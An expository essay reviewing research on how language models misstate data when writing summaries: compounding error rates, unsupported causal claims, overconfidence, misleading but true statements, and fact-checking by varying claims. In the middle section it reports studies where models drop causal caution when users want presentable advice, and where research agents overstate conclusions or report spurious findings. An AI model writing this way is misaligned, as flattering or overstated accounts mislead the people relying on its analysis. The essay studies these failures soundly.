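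With ten statements and p = 0.95, the share of fact sheets without any error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so about four in ten would contain at least one false statement. The next table gives this share for other values.

| Share of statements that are right | Documents of 10 statements | Documents of 30 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Real errors aren't always independent. If a query leaves out 2022, every statement in the document that relies on it may be wrong. If 95 percent of statements are correct and each document has ten, the share of documents without errors can be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. It is 95 percent when all the errors are in 5 percent of the documents, and 50 percent when no document has more than one.

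Errors in GPT-4.1's weather forecasts are distributed almost as if they were independent. If errors occur at random and average m per text, a share of about $e^{-m}$ of the texts has none. For m = 0.34, that is 71 percent, which leaves 29 percent with at least one incorrect fact. GPT-5.1 also found incorrect facts in 29 percent of the forecasts. This is only one model and one subject, but it suggests that the formula is approximately correct when a model writes directly from the data.

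The length of a text strongly affects how likely it is to contain an error. Kasner and Dušek point out that Mistral wrote longer texts than the other models, which gave it more opportunities for errors. The 16 descriptions in the ChartFI trial contained 938 points to verify, or about 59 each. If each point independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, only about one description in twenty would be entirely correct.

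An error rate also depends on how finely the annotator divides the text. In "Visits to Harbour rose by 50 percent to 300,000 in 2024", visits did rise and did reach 300,000, but the 50 percent is wrong. An annotator who counts whole sentences would mark one out of one as false, while one who counts separate statements would mark one out of three. A published rate of "95 percent accurate" is hard to interpret without knowing which unit the researchers counted.

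The rate per document is usually more relevant to someone about to publish a fact sheet, because a reader who spots one wrong number may doubt the others. Thomson and colleagues cite an industry panel's warning that even rare errors can make users lose trust in a system and abandon it.

### Do better models remove these errors?

Much of the evidence supports the view that this class of error is disappearing by itself as models improve. On the weather data, Song and colleagues recorded 5.06 incorrect facts per text for the version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), 2.52 for the 8-billion version and 1.70 for the 32-billion version. GPT-4.1 had 0.34.

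Better models also write better programs. The rules that Llama 3 70B wrote for Warczyński, Lango and Dušek still produced some false content. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) describes a similar system with rules written by GPT-4.1. Six specialists read its output for 100 inputs and found no hallucinations, compared with major ones in 5 percent of the texts that Llama 3.3 wrote directly. The problem looks close to solved for simple inputs like these, which were short lists of facts that required no calculation, although a sample of 100 can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

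Onderková and Dušek write in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that systems built on language models still make factual errors, especially in deeper inferences. GPT-4.1's results fit this pattern, with contradictions concentrated in the texts that had to summarize many numbers. Arithmetic errors will probably keep declining because models are improving and can use code for the calculations.

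Using a more capable model helps less when the input lacks necessary information, such as the note that the museum figures are in thousands. An excellent model might ask the user, or reason that a museum is unlikely to have had only 46 visits in a year. But a table of prices with no stated currency may contain no such clue.

Small error rates also add up when an organization produces a lot of text. If 99.9 percent of statements are correct, a company that generates 1,000 fact sheets of ten statements each would still produce about ten sheets with a false statement, without knowing which ones.

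A model that contradicts the data less often doesn't necessarily make fewer errors of other kinds. Of the errors that GPT-5.1 found in GPT-4.1's texts, only about 20 percent were incorrect facts, while about 70 percent were statements that the data could neither confirm nor refute. In texts about phones, GPT-4.1 contradicted the data far less often than the smallest Qwen3 model did (0.01 against 0.42 incorrect facts per text), but it added more uncheckable statements (1.04 against 0.61). A plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1 learned more about phones in training and included some of it in the texts. Some of those additions may well be true, but a reader who has only the phone data can't tell which.

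## Statements that claim more than the data can show

Overreach occurs when a text asserts a cause, a forecast or a certainty that the table can't support. One more fact wouldn't fix this, whereas someone with the manufacturer's specification sheet could probably settle most of the uncheckable statements that GPT-4.1 added to its texts about phones.

"Harbour recovered thanks to its new exhibition" is an example. It contains three statements:

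| Statement | What the museum table shows |
|---|---|
| Visits to Harbour rose in 2024. | True: they rose from 250,000 to 300,000. |
| Harbour had a new exhibition. | The table has no information on exhibitions. |
| The exhibition caused the rise. | The table neither supports this nor rules it out. |

A press release could confirm that the exhibition took place, but not that it had the claimed effect. Checking the sentence against the table won't reveal the problem, because no cell contradicts it.

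The exhibition may have caused the rise. Whether a statement overreaches depends on the evidence behind it, so a true statement can overreach, and the same sentence can be fine if the writer has better data. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about what it calls epistemic overreach, where a text can imply more than the evidence justifies without containing an obviously false claim.

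### Causes

A causal statement compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If V is the number of visits to Harbour in 2024, in thousands, the effect of the exhibition is

$$effect = V_{with} - V_{without} = 300 - V_{without}$$

The table gives Harbour's 300,000 visits, but not how many it would have had without the exhibition. If it would have had 250,000, the exhibition added 50,000. If building works had kept people away in 2023 and they would have come back anyway, the exhibition added nothing. The table is consistent with both explanations. Using the 2023 figure for the missing number assumes that nothing else changed between the two years.

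People often make causal errors when they write about data. These errors were the most common problem in the 700 mostly false or disputed data narratives that Fu and colleagues examined. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably make them too.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested three models on material that is close to a table. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed between 20 and 100 patients, stating whether each had received a treatment and whether each had recovered. The recovery rate was always the same with and without the treatment, as in this example from the paper:

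| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

The recovery rate is 40/100 both with and without the pill, so the data give no reason to think that it works. On a scale from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), GPT-4o mini rated the treatment 76 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. Ratings were no lower for treatments with invented names, so medical knowledge can't explain them. Models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, which could explain some of the lower scores, but hardly an average of 76. All three models are long outdated, though, and current ones would probably calculate the two rates first.

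#### Explanations of phone and wearable data

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test of unsupported explanations. They used three existing datasets on American college students (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience), which combine measurements from phones and wearables with the students' own reports of their mood. They selected 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average, and asked language models to explain the dip. Such data can show that a student moved much less than usual on a Tuesday, but they rarely show why.

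Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, wrote the explanations. Each model explained each of the 829 days six times, once for every combination of three amounts of evidence and two prompts, for a total of 14,922 explanations. The "open" prompt asked what may have caused the dip. The "bounded" prompt also told the models to stay within the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty.

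A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions in five groups. A "yes" meant that the explanation overreached. The last column below gives the average share of "yes" answers under the open prompt, with ranges across the three datasets.

| Group | Questions | An explanation overreaches if, for example, it… | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 3 | treats something that happened at the same time as the cause | 30–39% |
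| Confidence | 3 | presents a guess as established | 23–26% |
| Diagnosis | 3 | infers a state of mind that the data don't show | 17–22% |
| Missing context | 3 | takes missing data as a sign that nothing happened | 2–4% |
| Timing | 4 | makes a later event contribute to an earlier one | almost 0% |

The overall score is the share of all 16 questions answered "yes":

$$score = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers}}{16}$$

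Under the open prompt, the average score was 0.168 for StudentLife, 0.139 for GLOBEM and 0.142 for CollegeExperience. A score of 0.15 corresponds to 2.4 "yes" answers per explanation. It looks low partly because a quarter of the questions are about timing, which the models almost never got wrong. Typically, a model described the dip correctly and then attributed it to causes such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

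The scores depend heavily on the judge. Two of the researchers read 100 explanations and agreed in 75 percent of cases on whether an explanation overreached at all. This shows people can apply the questions fairly consistently, but not that Claude's answers were right.

The models received a few days of measurements for one person, which is fairly close to a source table. The task is less similar, because both prompts were about explaining an unusual day, while someone who uploads the museum table may only want a summary. These rates are therefore a better guide to tools that are prompted for causes, as Vu and colleagues do in their instructions to FactFlow's Fact Writer, than to tools that write plain summaries. The rates also come from small models, which may behave differently from the best current ones.

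#### Advice for a management meeting

Stronger models can recognize the problem, but whether they mention it depends on the request. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six short business scenarios in which a statistic seemed to show a benefit of AI. In one, companies that had adopted AI had 15 percent lower labor costs, but they may have differed from other companies in size or industry.

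Each scenario came in two versions with the same statistics. The academic version was a request to examine the data in terms of causal relationships, and the practical version was a request for advice that the user could present at a management meeting. Ten answers per model and version made 480 answers in total, which Claude Opus 4.7 scored from 0 to 3. Answers that scored at least 2 counted as cautious. To reach that score, an answer had to name a specific alternative explanation, while a vague "please consider carefully" scored only 1.

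Between 92 and 100 percent of each model's answers were cautious in the academic version, but only 7 to 18 percent were in the practical version. Nearly all the cautious practical answers came from a single scenario, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and one answer in 200 was cautious.

The academic prompt explicitly mentions causal relationships and the practical one doesn't, so the gap between their results may reflect that reminder as much as the difference between scholarship and business. The experiment also had only six scenarios, all in Japanese and about AI in companies, and Okumura separated the "How should we judge this?" scenario from the others only after reading the results. Still, a gap of more than 80 percentage points in every model is hard to dismiss, and users rarely include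 a reminder about causality when they ask for a summary.

The scenarios contained one or two statistics, not a table, and the answers gave advice instead of describing data. But data narratives are often used in management meetings, and a user who asks how to present Harbour's recovery to the board is making much the same kind of request as in the five scenarios where the answers were no longer cautious.

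### Forecasts and generalizations

A forecast extends a finding to a time that the table doesn't cover. The museum table gives three values for Harbour (400, 250 and 300), and simple methods lead to very different forecasts for 2025:

| Method | Visits to Harbour in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last change (+50,000) | 350,000 |
| Repeat the average yearly change since 2022 (−50,000) | 250,000 |
| Fit a straight line to the three years | 217,000 |

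The arithmetic is correct in each case, but one method predicts a rise and the other two predict a fall. The table gives no reason to prefer any of them. A writer can avoid overreach by stating the assumption: "If visits rise by as much as they did in 2024, Harbour will have 350,000 in 2025." Anyone can recompute that figure from the table, but without the condition the sentence becomes a prediction.

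Generalizations extend a finding to other places, people or circumstances. The Abbey, the Mill and the Tower all lost visitors in 2023 and again in 2024, and a model might generate the claim that "small museums are losing their audience." But the table covers only three small museums, whose visitors may have had local reasons to stay away.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. If 20 percent of the human summaries had overgeneralized, that ratio would mean about 55 percent of the models' summaries did, not the 97 percent found by multiplying 20 by 4.85. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones,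 so there is little reason to expect this problem to disappear as steadily as wrong numbers have.

More recent models still overgeneralize when they combine many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied seven systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

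To measure smoothing, the researchers had language models extract a report's main conclusions and search the cited documents twice, once for evidence supporting each conclusion and once for evidence limiting or contradicting it. The pipeline then sorted the evidence by topic, and a model judge scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers consider a conclusion materially smoothed if it scores 3 or higher. Across four sets of research questions, 23 to 32 percent of the conclusions from two OpenAI systems, GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6, met that threshold, compared with 46 to 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

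Some of the smoothed claims dropped a condition. One report described a type of image-recognition model as less prone to overfitting (learning its training examples too closely), although the evidence showed that such models can be more prone to it when data are scarce. Other claims combined findings that nobody had tested together. For example, three techniques can each make a model more efficient, but one report claimed that using all three would keep a very large model fast.

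Two people scored 73 of the claims and gave exactly the same score to 58 percent of them. One of them agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true rates may be lower than the published ones. The rates differ enough between systems that the ranking of the best and worst is probably right.

Research reports resemble fact sheets less than the sensor data do. Report writers have to reconcile many conflicting documents, whereas a fact sheet usually draws on a single table. The habit of dropping conditions is still relevant to fact sheets, though. "Harbour was the most visited of the four museums in 2024" has two conditions, the four museums and the year, and a slight rewording to "Harbour is the city's favorite museum" drops both.

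### Certainty

Words such as "proves", "clearly" and "confirms" can make any statement too strong, including one about a cause or a forecast. Singha Roy and colleagues found many examples, including one report's claim that a technique for training models on data from several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data. The evidence shows that the technique reduces the problem, but performance still gets worse as the differences grow.

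Softer wording helps only if there is some evidence for the claim. Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" still claims too much when nothing in the data indicates stress. Similarly, "Harbour's rise may reflect its new exhibition" is less certain than the original sentence, but it still picks one of many possible explanations without support from the table.

Excessive certainty is hard to measure because someone has to decide how certain a writer should have been. Official accident investigations offer a good standard, since many end with the finding that the cause is undetermined. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026), models received a short description of a real incident and an index of evidence items that they could request over several turns. They then had to either close the case and name the cause, or leave it open and identify what was missing.

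In one case, a small plane twice failed to climb and hit trees on its third takeoff. A test after the accident found low pressure in one engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official report left the reason for the loss of power undetermined. Gemini 3.8 Flash also wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but still closed the case.

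The official reports had left 41 of the main test's 64 cases undetermined. Gemini named the right cause in 84 percent of all the cases, but it treated 17 of the 41 undetermined cases as settled. GPT-6 Sol, acting as a judge, found that 91 percent of Gemini's answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers and put the figure at 55 percent. The count of 17 is stronger evidence than either percentage, because a program can produce it without anyone judging the wording.

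Bi and colleagues also tested whether the models' conclusions depended on the evidence. For 23 cases with a known cause, they removed the items needed to reach the conclusion. In a control, they instead removed the same number of other items. Gemini closed every case in the control and 93 percent of the cases without the crucial items. Another model had chosen the crucial items, so the remaining evidence may sometimes have been enough. It is unlikely to have been enough in almost every case, though, and the model that chose the items closed only 35 percent of the same reduced cases.

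These case files are very different from tables. They often contain more than a hundred items, and the models have to find a cause. But the evidence-removal test would be easy to adapt. A developer could delete the 2024 column from the museum table and see whether the model still writes that Harbour has recovered.

### More evidence and stricter instructions

In the audit of sensor data, giving models more data did not consistently make them speculate less. The audit started with activity, sleep and mood, then added information such as phone use and conversations, and finally added context such as location or academic calendars. For StudentLife, the average score under the open prompt (lower is better) hardly changed (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168). It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 for GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 for CollegeExperience, but only because Llama and Qwen did better. GPT-5-nano's scores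 were slightly higher with the most data than with the least in all three datasets.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can make a story plausible without showing that it is true. StudentLife included each student's deadlines, and a deadline is an obvious thing to blame for a bad night. Similarly, adding a column of exhibition openings to the museum table could make "thanks to its new exhibition" look grounded, but three years of data from one museum still wouldn't show what caused the rise.

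Instructions to stay within the evidence (the "bounded prompt") worked better, though not for every model. They lowered GPT-5-nano's average overreach score by about 60 percent, from 0.20–0.21 to about 0.08. Qwen's scores fell by only 6 to 18 percent. Llama's fell by 23 to 46 percent overall but rose slightly in a few conditions where they had been very low. Across all three models, the bounded prompt removed roughly 40 percent of the overreach.

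The research reports show that instructions and evidence can work better together. Luna had opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2 percent. Singha Roy and colleagues had each system write its reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table gives the share of claims that were materially smoothed.

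| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

A model that writes from a small table has all of its evidence in the prompt, but FactFlow's Fact Idea Composer proposes facts from only a description of the table. Showing the Composer the data may therefore prevent more unsupported claims than telling it to be careful.

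A reminder after the first draft can also help. Okumura followed each practical answer with the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Afterward, 73 percent of Gemini's answers and 93 to 100 percent of the other models' answers were cautious. Evidently the models could name the alternative explanations but had left them out. But the reminder indicates what kind of problem to look for, and the test included no case in which a causal claim was justified, so the results can't show whether the models became more discerning or would add the same warning to anything.

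Bi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 545 worked investigations, including both cases that should be closed and cases that should be left open. The share of undetermined cases that the model left open rose from 19 to 93 percent, and overstated answers fell from 97 to 35 percent. However, the model then closed too few of the cases that it should have closed, only 45 percent, down from 81 percent. A second round of training, which rewarded correct decisions about whether to close a case, brought that figure back to 81 percent, and the model still left 85 percent of the undetermined cases open.

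Part of that success may have little to do with weighing evidence. In this dataset, investigations of light aircraft usually end without identifying a cause, while those by several other safety boards usually identify one. A rule based only on a case's source does about as well as the fully trained model (83.0 against 83.3 percent, averaged over the two kinds of case). Among cases from the same source, where that rule is no better than chance, the model still reached 74 percent, so it had learned something from the evidence too. A version trained without examples of open cases never left a case open.

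### Should a data narrative give causes?

Since neither instructions nor training removes overreach completely, a developer might prefer a simple rule: the narrator adds no causes. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. The narrator's evidence is the source table.
2. A table of recorded values usually fits several causal stories.
3. If the evidence fits several stories equally well, it gives no reason to pick one of them.
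4. Readers are likely to take a sentence in a fact sheet as a finding from its data.

A language model that states a cause the data don't show is presenting a guess as a finding. Some researchers already write prompts to prevent this. In *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025), for example, the instructions for describing scientific tables tell the model not to "introduce new information or speculate."

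The second step has exceptions. If the city had given free tickets to randomly chosen residents, a table comparing their visits with those of other residents could support a causal statement, provided the narrator knew that the choice was random. Banning the word "because" would also go too far, since it can describe arithmetic rather than people's reasons for visiting, as in "Total visits rose in 2024 because Harbour gained more than the other three museums lost." Harbour gained 50,000 visits and the others lost 10,000, 5,000 and 2,000, so the total rose by 33,000.

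The more serious objection is that readers want explanations. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that people value causal, coherent explanations, even when these gloss over uncertainty. Vu and colleagues expect background knowledge to help readers with unfamiliar data, and such knowledge is often correct. A table of museum visits from 2019 to 2021 would show a sharp drop in many cities, and a summary that didn't mention the pandemic would be unhelpful. Readers who get no explanation may also make up their own, which could be worse than the model's.

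I think the objection shows that a fact sheet may need causal statements, but it doesn't justify the narrator presenting them as part of the data.

A sentence that claims more than the data can show needs its own source and a label that readers can see. "According to the museum's annual report, a new exhibition brought visitors back" meets the first requirement. A checker can open the report and confirm that it contains the claim. The museum may be wrong, or too eager to credit its own exhibition, but readers know whose explanation it is. Phrases such as "experts believe" and "this may be due to" don't name a source that readers can look up.

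If no source exists, the narrator can still say something useful. Zhu and colleagues propose showing separately what the data contain, what is missing, what they weakly suggest and what nobody can conclude from them. For Harbour, that might look like this:

- **Observed:** Visits rose from 250,000 in 2023 to 300,000 in 2024, but were still below the 400,000 of 2022.
- **Missing:** The table has no information on exhibitions, closures or ticket prices.
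- **Weakly suggested:** The other three museums lost visitors in 2024, so the reason for the rise may be specific to Harbour.
- **Not possible to conclude:** Why more people visited Harbour.

This explanation takes up more space on a one-page fact sheet than "thanks to its new exhibition" and is less satisfying to read. Zhu and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find such explanations useful, or whether they notice when an ordinary explanation claims more than the evidence supports.

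## True statements that still mislead

A summary with no invented causes and no wrong numbers can still misinform its readers. A misleading statement is one that is likely to leave readers with a false belief, whether or not it is accurate. All three of these statements are true of the museum table:

| Statement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| "Total visits rose by 5.7 percent from 2023 to 2024." | 616 / 583 − 1 = 0.057 |
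| "Total visits fell by 17.9 percent from 2022 to 2024." | 616 / 750 − 1 = −0.179 |
| "Only one of the four museums had more visits in 2024 than in 2023." | Harbour: 300 against 250 |

Someone who reads only the first statement will probably conclude that the museums are doing well. But comparing a year with the previous one is normal, and a museum director who remembers 2022 will read the 5.7 percent correctly. An omission misleads when the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion, and whether it would depends partly on what the reader already knows.

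### Averages, denominators and vague words

Combining groups can hide what happened to most of them. Visits fell at three of the four museums in 2024, but Harbour's gain raised the mean from 145,750 to 154,000. "The average museum had more visits in 2024" is therefore true of the mean, even though the median, halfway between the two middle museums' figures, fell from 142,500 to 135,000.

A combined figure can even move in the opposite direction from every group in it, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose two of the museums also recorded the share of visits that ended with a top rating:

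| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 20% of 250,000 visits | 21% of 300,000 visits |
| Abbey | 80% of 190,000 visits | 81% of 180,000 visits |
| Both | 45.9% of 440,000 visits | 43.5% of 480,000 visits |

The share of top ratings rose at both museums, but the combined share fell because Harbour, which has low ratings, received a larger share of the visits in 2024. The statement "Top ratings became less common in 2024" is accurate for the two museums together, although neither got worse.

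Counts can mislead when readers need a rate. "The Abbey lost twice as many visits as the Mill in 2024" is true (10,000 against 5,000) and makes the Abbey's year look worse, but each museum lost 5.3 percent of its visits. A program could find each museum's total visits in the table, but often the data doesn't include the denominator. DataShot's sheet on shark attacks, for example, had no figures on how many men and women went swimming. Fu and colleagues cite a claim that the United States ran more COVID-19 tests in eight days than South Korea did in eight weeks. The United States has more than six times as many people, so the totals are a poor measure of how thoroughly either country tested.

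Vague words leave readers to fill in a number. The museums lost 167,000 visits in 2023 and regained 33,000 in 2024, about a fifth of the loss. A writer could defend describing that rise as "visits recovered in 2024", but many readers will think visits returned to their old level. Readers can also misread an exact number. Harbour's share of all visits rose from 42.9 to 48.7 percent, an increase of 5.8 percentage points or 13.6 percent. Someone who reads that the share "rose by 13.6 percent" may well think it rose by 13.6 percentage points.

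Readers can also mistake what a number measures. Fu and colleagues mention people who treat high turnout among registered voters as a sign of election fraud, when turnout only measures how many of those voters took part. The museum table counts visits rather than people, so Harbour's rise in 2024 might come from the same people going more often.

### What the TIC taxonomy can show

Fu and colleagues sorted problems like these, along with plain errors, into a taxonomy called TIC (Taxonomy of Issues in Data Communication). They started from 34 earlier publications and revised the categories while labeling 700 real data narratives. TIC has six main groups:

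| Where the problem lies | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Early COVID-19 counts contain too many hospital patients. |
| Analysis | A writer compares countries' total cases without adjusting for population. |
| Chart | The vertical axis runs upside down, so a rise looks like a fall. |
| Text | "Unemployment dropped by 5%" gives no group or period. |
| Reasoning | A writer picks the one time window that shows the desired trend. |
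| Interpretation | Readers assume that everyone in a group is close to its average. |

The categories overlap, and one narrative can have several labels. For example, a missing population figure is an analysis problem that can lead to a faulty comparison in the reasoning.

The reasoning group includes "scope dilution", a problem that Fu and colleagues didn't find in earlier work. The writer makes a number look unimportant by placing it in a context that is far too broad, such as presenting COVID-19 deaths as a small fraction of the whole population. This is almost the reverse of picking a narrow time window. A checker who asks only whether a summary gives enough context could miss scope dilution.

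The researchers chose the 700 narratives for being problematic, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often data narratives mislead. Three hundred were claims that professional fact-checkers had rated false or partly true. Another 200 came from research collections, including COVID-19 posts that other researchers had marked for possible errors. The last 200 came from three websites that dispute the scientific consensus on climate or vaccines. The researchers didn't select any narratives for being written by a language model, so the collection provides no error rate for models.

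Wrong numbers appeared in 35.0 percent of the fact-checked claims. Misleading narratives on the three websites relied less on wrong numbers and more on selective use of plausible evidence, which the researchers found in 24.4 percent of cases. A writer may therefore be able to persuade readers without getting any number wrong.

The percentages are approximate even for this collection. Fu and colleagues did not report how closely independent annotators agreed, and one annotator labeled most of the material. In one passage they call causal errors the most common problem, but wrong numbers rank first in their tally (20.2 percent), followed by text that doesn't match its chart (16.6 percent) and selective reasoning (14.5 percent).

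### Testing a claim by varying it

A checker can test whether a claim is selective by changing the choices behind it and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. Wu, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) developed this test in *Toward Computational Fact-Checking* for claims that are "correct but nonetheless misleading".

The main example is Rudy Giuliani's claim in a 2007 debate that adoptions in New York City "went up 65 to 70 percent" when he was mayor. The figure is correct for 1996–2001 compared with 1990–1995, but Giuliani took office in 1994, so most of the earlier period was before his time. Adoptions rose steadily until 1998, when growth began to slow. Between his first and second four-year terms, the total fell by 1 percent.

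Wu and colleagues treat such a claim as a database query with parameters. The parameters of Giuliani's claim are the length of the two periods (six years), the end of the second period (2001) and the distance between the periods (six years). Data for 1989 to 2012 allow 2,300 combinations of these parameters, so a politician or a language model has many comparisons to choose from.

If the original claim has the result r₀ and a changed version has the result r, the relative strength of the new version is

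$$S = \frac{r}{r_0} - 1$$

For a claimed rise, a negative S means the change weakens the claim. Giuliani's comparison gives a ratio of 1.665, and comparing his two terms gives 0.99, so S is about −0.41.

Not every change makes sense, so each version p gets a weight w(p), and the weights add up to 1. In the adoption example, periods four or eight years apart get extra weight because mayors serve four-year terms, and versions close to the original claim count for more than distant ones. *Computational Fact Checking through Query Perturbations* (2017), a longer version of the paper, uses these weights to define two measures:

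$$fairness = \sum_p w(p)\,S(p)$$

$$robustness = \exp\left(-\sum_p w(p)\,\min(0, S(p))^2\right)$$

Fairness is the average strength of the alternatives. It is 0 for an unbiased claim and negative for an overstated one. Robustness counts only the alternatives that weaken the claim, and it is 1 if there are none. A claim can be fair without being robust if stronger and weaker alternatives cancel out. This partly happens with Giuliani's claim, which scores better on fairness than on robustness.

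The start year is the parameter to vary in the claim "Total visits rose by 5.7 percent from 2023 to 2024". The ratio of 2024 visits to 2023 visits is 616/583, or 1.057. With 2022 as the start year, the ratio is 616/750, or 0.821, which is a fall of 17.9 percent.

| Start year | Ratio | Strength S | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.057 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2022 | 0.821 | −0.223 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, fairness is 0.5 × (−0.223) = −0.111, so the claim is overstated. Robustness is exp(−0.5 × 0.223²), or 0.976, which looks reassuringly close to 1 even though changing the start year turns a rise into a fall. The formula measures how far the ratio moves but not whether it crosses 1, so a practical checker should test separately for a change of direction.

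The opposite claim, "Total visits fell by 17.9 percent from 2022 to 2024", gets the same scores. (For a claimed fall, Wu and colleagues invert the fraction, so S is r₀/r − 1.) With equal weights, the measures give no reason to prefer one start year over the other, so reporting both changes is sensible.

Unequal weights would favor one of the claims. If a checker considers year-on-year comparisons standard and gives 2022 a weight of 0.2, fairness is −0.045 for the rise and −0.178 for the fall. Somebody has to choose the weights, because they can't be derived from the table. Wu and colleagues note that yearly adoption figures don't show that a mayor's terms are natural periods to compare. A language model could probably suggest such periods, but the check would then depend partly on the model's judgment.

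The same method can find counterarguments by searching for the most sensible change that weakens a claim. For Giuliani's claim, the 2014 paper gave a rise of 17 percent between the beginning and end of his time in office. The longer version replaced this with the 1 percent fall because single years fluctuate more. But this figure is also selective because it hides the steady growth before 1998. A chart of all the years would inform readers better than either number.

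Wu and colleagues also apply the method to claims that omit their parameters. If a museum summary contained only "visits rose by 20 percent", a program could try every museum and every pair of years. The only match is Harbour from 2023 to 2024, so a reader who thought the sentence described all four museums would be wrong.

Sometimes a figure means little until it is compared with the same figure for another person or group. A 2010 television ad claimed that Jim Marshall, a Democratic congressman, had voted with Republican leaders 65 percent of the time. Since 2007, he had voted with the Republican leader John Boehner 56 percent of the time. Even Jim Clyburn, one of the Democrats' own leaders, had voted with Boehner 44 percent of the time over that period, because many votes in Congress aren't controversial.

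*Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024) describes how later researchers tested claims by moving the start and end points of trend lines and changing the weights behind rankings. All of these tests need a table that contains the alternatives.

Cherry-picking is harder to detect when there is no table to vary. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a fact-checking system that retrieved written evidence and gave a verdict. Its prototypes scored close to zero on claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Fewer than 7 percent of the training examples had that label. Current models would probably do better.

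### Patterns found by searching

The adoption example starts from one claim and looks for alternatives, but software that generates data facts usually searches through many possible facts and keeps the most striking. These facts can mislead even if nobody is trying to persuade anyone, because some patterns in any large table are there by chance.

Statisticians often call a pattern significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. A single test on pure noise therefore has a 5 percent chance of a false finding. For 20 independent tests,

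$$P(\text{at least one false finding}) = 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A table with 20 columns of unrelated numbers has 190 pairs of columns. Testing every pair for a correlation at the 5% significance level would produce 9.5 false findings on average.

Suppose a program searches Harbour's daily figures and reports that "Harbour had more visits on odd-numbered dates in 2024." Anyone can confirm this from the data, but a reader could wrongly expect the same in 2025. The summary omits the other patterns the program tried, so the reader can't tell how easily chance could have produced this one.

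The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each pattern has to meet a threshold of 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent, which brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5 percent. But this requires counting every test the analyst tried, including those that looked uninteresting, and it makes real but weak patterns harder to detect.

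#### Human analysts

People made these errors long before language models did. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) asked participants to explore artificial datasets whose real patterns the researchers knew. More than 60 percent of the insights participants reported were false.

Even when an analyst tests every pattern at the 5 percent significance level, 60 percent of the findings can be false. Suppose an analyst tests 100 possible patterns, of which 10 are real, and detects 8 of the real ones. At the 5 percent level, the 90 patterns that aren't real produce 4.5 false findings on average, so 4.5 of 12.5 findings, or 36 percent, are false. The share is higher if fewer of the patterns are real or the threshold is looser than 5 percent.

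The task also matters. *Odds and insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the 2018 participants were given an open-ended request to report "any reliable observations", while another study with specific tasks found a rate of about 20 percent. A prompt like "Summarize this table" is closer to the open-ended request. In the paper's own experiment, charts showing uncertainty led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for multiple comparisons.

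#### Language-model agents

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) tested whether agents (language models that can run code and decide what to do next) report patterns in noise. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. It could try different forecasting models and then had to say whether its forecast would beat the historical average. In 110 of the datasets, none of the predictors was related to the returns.

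The four agents nevertheless reported a successful forecast in 16 to 44 percent of those 110 datasets. A standard statistical test that corrected for the number of predictors produced the same error in 8 percent. But the agents did better than someone who reports the best result without a correction. In a subset of 80 datasets, at least one predictor passed the uncorrected 5 percent threshold in 51 percent of cases, while the agents were wrong in 16 to 42 percent.

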